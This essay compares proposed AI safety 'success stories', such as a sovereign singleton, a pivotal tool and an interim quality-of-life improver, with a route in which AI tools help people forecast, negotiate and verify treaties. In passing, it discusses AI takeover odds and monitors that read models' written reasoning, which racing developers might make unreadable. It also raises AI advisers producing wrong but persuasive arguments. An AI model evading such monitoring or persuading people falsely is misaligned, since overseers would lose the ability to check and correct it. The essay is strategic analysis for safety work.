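Dai had noticed that AI safety researchers often say they want "safe and efficient AIs" but don't always mean the same thing. He thought it would be clearer to ask for their success stories, scenarios in which their work contributes to a good outcome. He had heard five main ones:

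- A sovereign singleton is a superhuman AI that takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
- A pivotal tool carries out one limited but decisive task, such as shutting down every dangerous AI project, and then waits for instructions.
- A corrigible contender acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes successfully with other AIs for influence over the future.
- An interim quality-of-life improver is a relatively safe, limited AI that cures diseases and solves technical problems while world powers hold back more capable systems.
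- A research assistant helps a leading AI project extend its lead, and so prepares the way for one of the more definitive endings.

Dai named each scenario after the AI in it, which one reader found slightly confusing. In the interim scenario, the AI matters less than a treaty in which world powers limit the development or use of advanced AI, so that researchers have time to learn how to build a system that is both very safe and very capable. Dai thought that releasing useful AI in the meantime might be good politics, morally right, or both.

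People might not have to give up much while they waited. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that if the most advanced AI stopped improving today, existing abilities could still drive years of innovation and growth, given enough data centres.

### What does "human safety" mean?

Dai compared the five scenarios on seven points. The least familiar is how much each one relies on "human safety", and a reader asked whether this meant people's competence at philosophy, the absence of bad actors, or something else. Another reader answered with examples from Dai's earlier writing in which AI does roughly what people ask but the people go wrong. AI could give people power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer them pleasures that are hard to resist, like a much stronger version of social media. An AI sincerely trying to help might produce moral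 arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

Dai also gives an example of how badly prepared people might be. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never plans to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? People's moral instincts developed in a narrow range of situations, and Dai doubts they are reliable so far outside that range.

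One reader took the opposite view and trusted instinct more than reflection. Someone might have a grand theory that requires killing a whole class of people, and only through gut feeling would they recognise that this was wrong. Dai later suggested treating instinct and reflection as checks on each other. That would also be sensible advice for a government using AI advisers. A minister who feels sick at the recommended policy has a reason to reconsider it, even if the argument for it seems perfect.

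The readers also disagreed about how much a pivotal tool relies on human safety. One thought the reliance was very small, because highly competent and careful people would build the tool and use it to prevent the dangers Dai described. Another replied that having such people made human failure less likely but did not reduce the reliance. Airline passengers depend on a good pilot just as much as on a bad one, even though a good pilot is less likely to crash.

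The collective-judgement route also depends heavily on people, because it leaves nearly every important choice to them. Its tools should make bad choices less likely.

### How do they compare on Dai's seven points?

Dai's research assistant is in the table because it also prepares for a later ending. Dai calls his ratings of difficulty and human safety subjective, and the ratings for the collective-judgement route are just as debatable.

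| Point of comparison | Interim quality-of-life improver | Research assistant | Collective-judgement route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (how far AI acts without a person involved) | Low | Low | Low for advisers, medium for delegates and inspectors |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Low | Low | Low to medium |
| Reliance on human safety | Medium | Medium | High |
| Capability advantage needed over competitors | None | Low | None |
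| Tolerates safety measures that make AI less capable | Yes | Some | Some before an agreement, yes afterwards |
| Assumes strong global coordination | Yes | No | No, although some tools need a little |
| Controlled access | Yes | Yes | Mixed |

An AI that only gives advice has little autonomy. An AI delegate that exchanges hundreds of offers before its owner looks at the result has more, and an AI that enforces a treaty by itself has even more.

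The safety problems are probably harder than in Dai's scenario, even when the AI has similar abilities. Doctors can test an AI-designed drug on a few hundred patients before anyone else takes it, but governments have no comparable way to test a treaty before they adopt it. Rivals also have a strong reason to deceive an AI arms inspector, while hardly anyone would gain by deceiving an AI searching for a cancer drug.

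Dai rates reliance on human safety as medium for the interim scenario and high for pivotal tools and corrigible contenders. A plausible reason is that the treaty prevents anyone from having the most dangerous powers and postpones irreversible decisions. On the collective-judgement route, people must decide whether to have a treaty, what it should forbid and when it should end, with help from AI tools that might persuade them of something false. Better forecasts would correct some of their factual mistakes, but wouldn't make a president less tempted by new power.

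Neither scenario requires one side to have better AI than the other. A large lead could be a disadvantage on the collective-judgement route, because the country behind would have trouble checking the leading country's advisers. The tools have to arrive before the dangers they are meant to address, but Dai's comparison has no row for timing.

A treaty makes it easier to accept safety measures that reduce an AI's abilities, because nobody has to keep up with a reckless competitor. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. Developers in a race might switch to a form of reasoning that people can't read if it worked better. In *Introducing Plan A*, developers have no reason to hurry, so they keep the reasoning readable. Before a treaty, a government that chose a safer but weaker negotiating agent might get worse terms,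 as Anthropic's employees did when they had the weaker model. A mediator or inspector that both sides share can be slow and careful without putting either at a disadvantage.

Controlled access, in Dai's sense, means that only a few people can use the AI. This can work when everyone else needs only what the AI produces. Patients, for example, can take a drug without instructing the system that designed it. But voters will get little from an AI forecaster they can't question. Forethought wants to make this kind of strategic information widely available. Its *AI for civilizational sanity*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, discusses how individual tools might eventually become part of the background infrastructure of decision-making.

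An arms inspector is different, because only a few authorised officials should be able to instruct it. The powerful may also get the other tools first. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, expects AI companies and governments to have a big advantage in developing these tools when transformative AI arrives, because they will have access to the best models. He wants to impress them with AI advice early so that they invest in it and prepare properly. Starting with them may be the quickest way to improve the most important decisions, but until access widens, members of the public will be less well equipped than the people they are trying to supervise.

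### Where did Dai get the idea?

The best argument for treating the two scenarios as one comes from the history of Dai's interim scenario. Dai credited it to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah but couldn't find where Shah had described it. Shah thought it might have been in his own proposal for AI that follows human norms.

Shah hoped that AI could learn what not to do, as children learn not to litter, take other people's things or say certain things in public. Shah thought this might be easier than learning people's values, which people themselves can't define. An AI that knew what not to do might be safe enough to avoid a catastrophe, and ordinary research would gradually make it more useful. People would stay in charge of the general direction of the future and use AI to develop technology and make better decisions. If they still wanted an AI that pursued their values without supervision,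 they could take time to work out those values, solve the alignment problem and then build one.

This original version includes better decisions, which Dai's summary leaves out. It also doesn't assume a treaty. Dai thought the treaty was the main difference between them and asked whether Shah also had strong global coordination in mind. Shah called coordination "more of a free variable", since the world might not need much of it if norm-following AI were as competitive as any other kind, but would need a lot if powerful unaligned AI were very easy to build. He thought he and Dai might differ only in presentation, with Dai emphasising coordination and Shah emphasising norms, technology and quality of life.

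There is a reasonable case for reading Dai's type broadly, as covering any scenario in which AI helps people make better decisions, however much they coordinate. The collective-judgement route is then the version in which those decisions include a treaty. But neither Dai nor Shah suggested in this exchange that AI would produce the coordination. Under Shah's proposal, whether a treaty is needed depends mostly on how the technology turns out. The collective-judgement route assumes that people need a treaty and can't yet get one, and the purpose of the tools is to improve their chances.

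Shah also saw a resemblance to the "Great Deliberation", the idea that humanity should stabilise the world and then work out what it wants to do. Dai mentioned the "Long Reflection" of the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and Shah agreed that it was the same concept. AI that helped people deliberate would be useful during such a period, perhaps more than AI that cured diseases. But the world has to be stable before the period can begin, and this idea also doesn't explain how people would stabilise it.

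### Does some agreement have to come first?

The two scenarios could happen one after the other. The tools would help produce a treaty, and Dai's scenario would begin once governments signed it.

If this is right, calling the whole sequence an interim quality-of-life improver leaves out what may be the most valuable part. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and a 25% chance under a race. If there is a 10% chance that America attempts the plan, and it races otherwise, the overall chance of avoiding takeover is about 30%. Tools that doubled the chance of an attempt to 20% would raise the overall figure to about 34%. Tools that made an attempt go better, raising the chance of avoiding takeover under the plan from 72% to 82%, would add only one percentage point. Improving the attempt would help more than making it likelier if a treaty were already very likely,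 since most of the remaining risk would then come after the treaty.

Plan A reverses this sequence, since the deal comes before most of the tools. Semafor says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. On the scenario's website, the AI Futures Project lists verification under "Plan A Policies", but puts its supplement on AI for epistemics under "Speculative Analysis", beside the one on governing space. The group apparently regards verification as part of the plan and wiser voters as something that may or may not come with it.

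The tools also differ in how much agreement they need before they can work. A government can use a forecaster or consult its own public without anyone else's permission. In *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, Douglas counts it as an advantage that people can do much of the work unilaterally, by building the tools, and that much of the progress reinforces itself. A mediator, however, needs both sides to confide in it. An inspector needs even more agreement, since both governments must approve the model, let engineers install equipment and agree on what the inspector may report.

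Governments might get past this by starting with small promises. In the earlier race example, a state that faced a 60% risk of catastrophe needed 62% confidence in its rival before it paused. Suppose its confidence is only 40%, and the two sides agree to report one type of AI accident to each other, with a simple AI system checking the reports. A trustworthy rival would keep this promise 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one would keep it 50% of the time. The state's confidence would rise to about 56% after one kept promise and about 71% after two, which is enough for it to pause.

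The American and Chinese plan for an AI incident channel could become a first step of this kind. But a government that intended to cheat on a big treaty might build trust by keeping every small promise. If untrustworthy governments behaved as well as trustworthy ones while the stakes were low, the state's confidence would stay at 40% however many promises its rival kept. Small agreements would still give both sides practice with the equipment, but eventually one of them would have to take a larger risk.

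Getting an agreement and living under it therefore overlap. Some agreement comes before the more demanding tools, which then make a bigger agreement possible. The work also continues after the treaty is made, because people still have to maintain it and decide when to end it.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader and one of the plan's authors disagreed about what a society should do with the extra time, apart from curing diseases and studying alignment. The reader wanted a much longer pause so that people could first use technology to raise human intelligence. The author was less keen, partly because smarter people might just build superintelligence faster, and mentioned other ways the world could be better prepared in a few decades, including better public judgement, open-source lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy. The reader thought most of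 these were obviously much weaker, and doubted that public judgement would improve in any powerful way unless people became more intelligent.

The author's answer is closer to Dai's concern with human safety, because intelligence alone doesn't make anyone careful. If tools for better judgement had most of their effect during the pause, Dai's description would be right about the order of events but would give the AI too small a role. The tools would make people better able to decide whether to end the pause.

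### Which description fits which scenario?

Plan A comes closest to Dai's interim scenario in the years between the treaty and superintelligence, though it doesn't match every entry in the table. Its AI equals the best human experts by 2035, so it is limited only compared with superintelligence. Everyone in the world can use it, while Dai assumed controlled access.

Plan A also has elements of other scenarios in Dai's classification. The AIs that work on alignment in the later 2030s are research assistants, and an AI with the final say over nuclear weapons has some of the authority of a sovereign singleton. This fits his classification, since Dai thought people could recombine the features of his scenarios and left out some combinations only to save space.

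Aguirre's proposal in *Keep The Future Human* also fits the interim scenario fairly well, except that the wait has no natural end.

The collective-judgement route only partly fits Dai's description of a research assistant. Both help people prepare for a later, more definitive outcome, and Dai doesn't assume global coordination for either the assistant or its users. The description suits supporters who still expect aligned superintelligence eventually and want wiser people in charge when it arrives. But Dai's research assistant belongs to one AI project, which uses it to get further ahead of its competitors. A treaty mediator has to serve both sides, and rivals would have more reason to fear a project that was pulling away from them. Forethought's proposals for automated safety research fit Dai's description much better than its negotiation tools do.

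Douglas's proposal is the strongest candidate for a separate type, because he presents societal uplift as an alternative to aiming for aligned superintelligence. A society that could keep removing the dangers it created would already have reached a good outcome, whether or not it ever built superintelligence. This type also includes Ammann's growing coalition and the scenario in *The Choice Transition* where a broad coalition takes charge.

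Whether this is the "interim quality-of-life improver" scenario depends on the threshold claim, or at least on Douglas's weaker version, that there is a tipping point. If there is no such point, better judgement would only provide more time. Dai's word "interim" would then be accurate, though "quality-of-life improver" would still be a poor description of AI used for arms inspection.

The most cautious view is that these tools would help in all five of Dai's scenarios rather than being a sixth. Before anyone built a sovereign singleton, people would have to decide whose values it should follow, and deliberation tools could help. A corrigible contender would need users who had thought carefully about what they wanted. The owners of a pivotal tool would also need help after using it. In the discussion of his classification, Dai pointed out that a group that had disabled all its rivals' AI projects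 would face a world it had destabilised, with many governments trying to get hold of its AI. A good mediator would be valuable at that point if other parties were still willing to talk to the group.

Douglas partly shares this view. He called his approach "likely complementary" to aligning powerful AI, and thought people might need to do some of it anyway to handle transformative AI well. The interim view fits current tools better than the more ambitious descriptions do, because a forecasting system or a consultation platform doesn't commit anyone to a particular future. But it isn't very informative, because many kinds of work would fit it equally well. One reader of Dai's classification thought safety research was so early that most technical work could contribute to most of the success stories, and wiser people would presumably improve them all.

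Narrow, apparently safe AI does not always help either. An entry added in October 2020 to *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list Dai started, describes persuasion tools or other narrow AI damaging collective epistemics so badly that humanity stumbles into disaster. A treaty that held back superintelligence but allowed these tools could therefore give researchers more time while making everyone else less able to use that time well.

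The label "interim quality-of-life improver" fits the period after a treaty, but it is misleading for the collective-judgement route as a whole because it leaves out the work of reaching a treaty and implies that AI is mainly a source of cures and inventions. The most ambitious versions of the route fit best in a separate scenario type, while "an aid to other scenarios" adequately describes plans only to build a better forecaster.

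### What should a better name say?

Douglas admits that the approach still lacks a "true name". "AI for epistemics" is too narrow, because the plan also involves coordination and reforming institutions. He suspects that the best version would also give people some direct influence and power, though he is confused about how central that is. "AI" may be misleading too, since one of his readers thought the most successful recent example was probably Community Notes, which uses a fairly simple algorithm. Douglas agreed that a lot of the work would probably not involve language models.

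In a later discussion of success stories, one reader wanted to sort them by what they assume about the world, such as whether governments ever sign a serious treaty on AI. Sorting them this way would clear up most of the confusion between the collective-judgement route and Dai's scenario, which requires such a treaty. The collective-judgement route covers the years before a treaty exists, and governments may never sign one.

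A useful name would therefore make clear that people keep making the decisions, that the tools are meant to change what they can agree on, and whether the result is temporary. "AI-assisted human steering" conveys the first point and hints at the second. Supporters would still have to add "until we can build superintelligence safely" or "for as long as we like", and they don't all agree on which.
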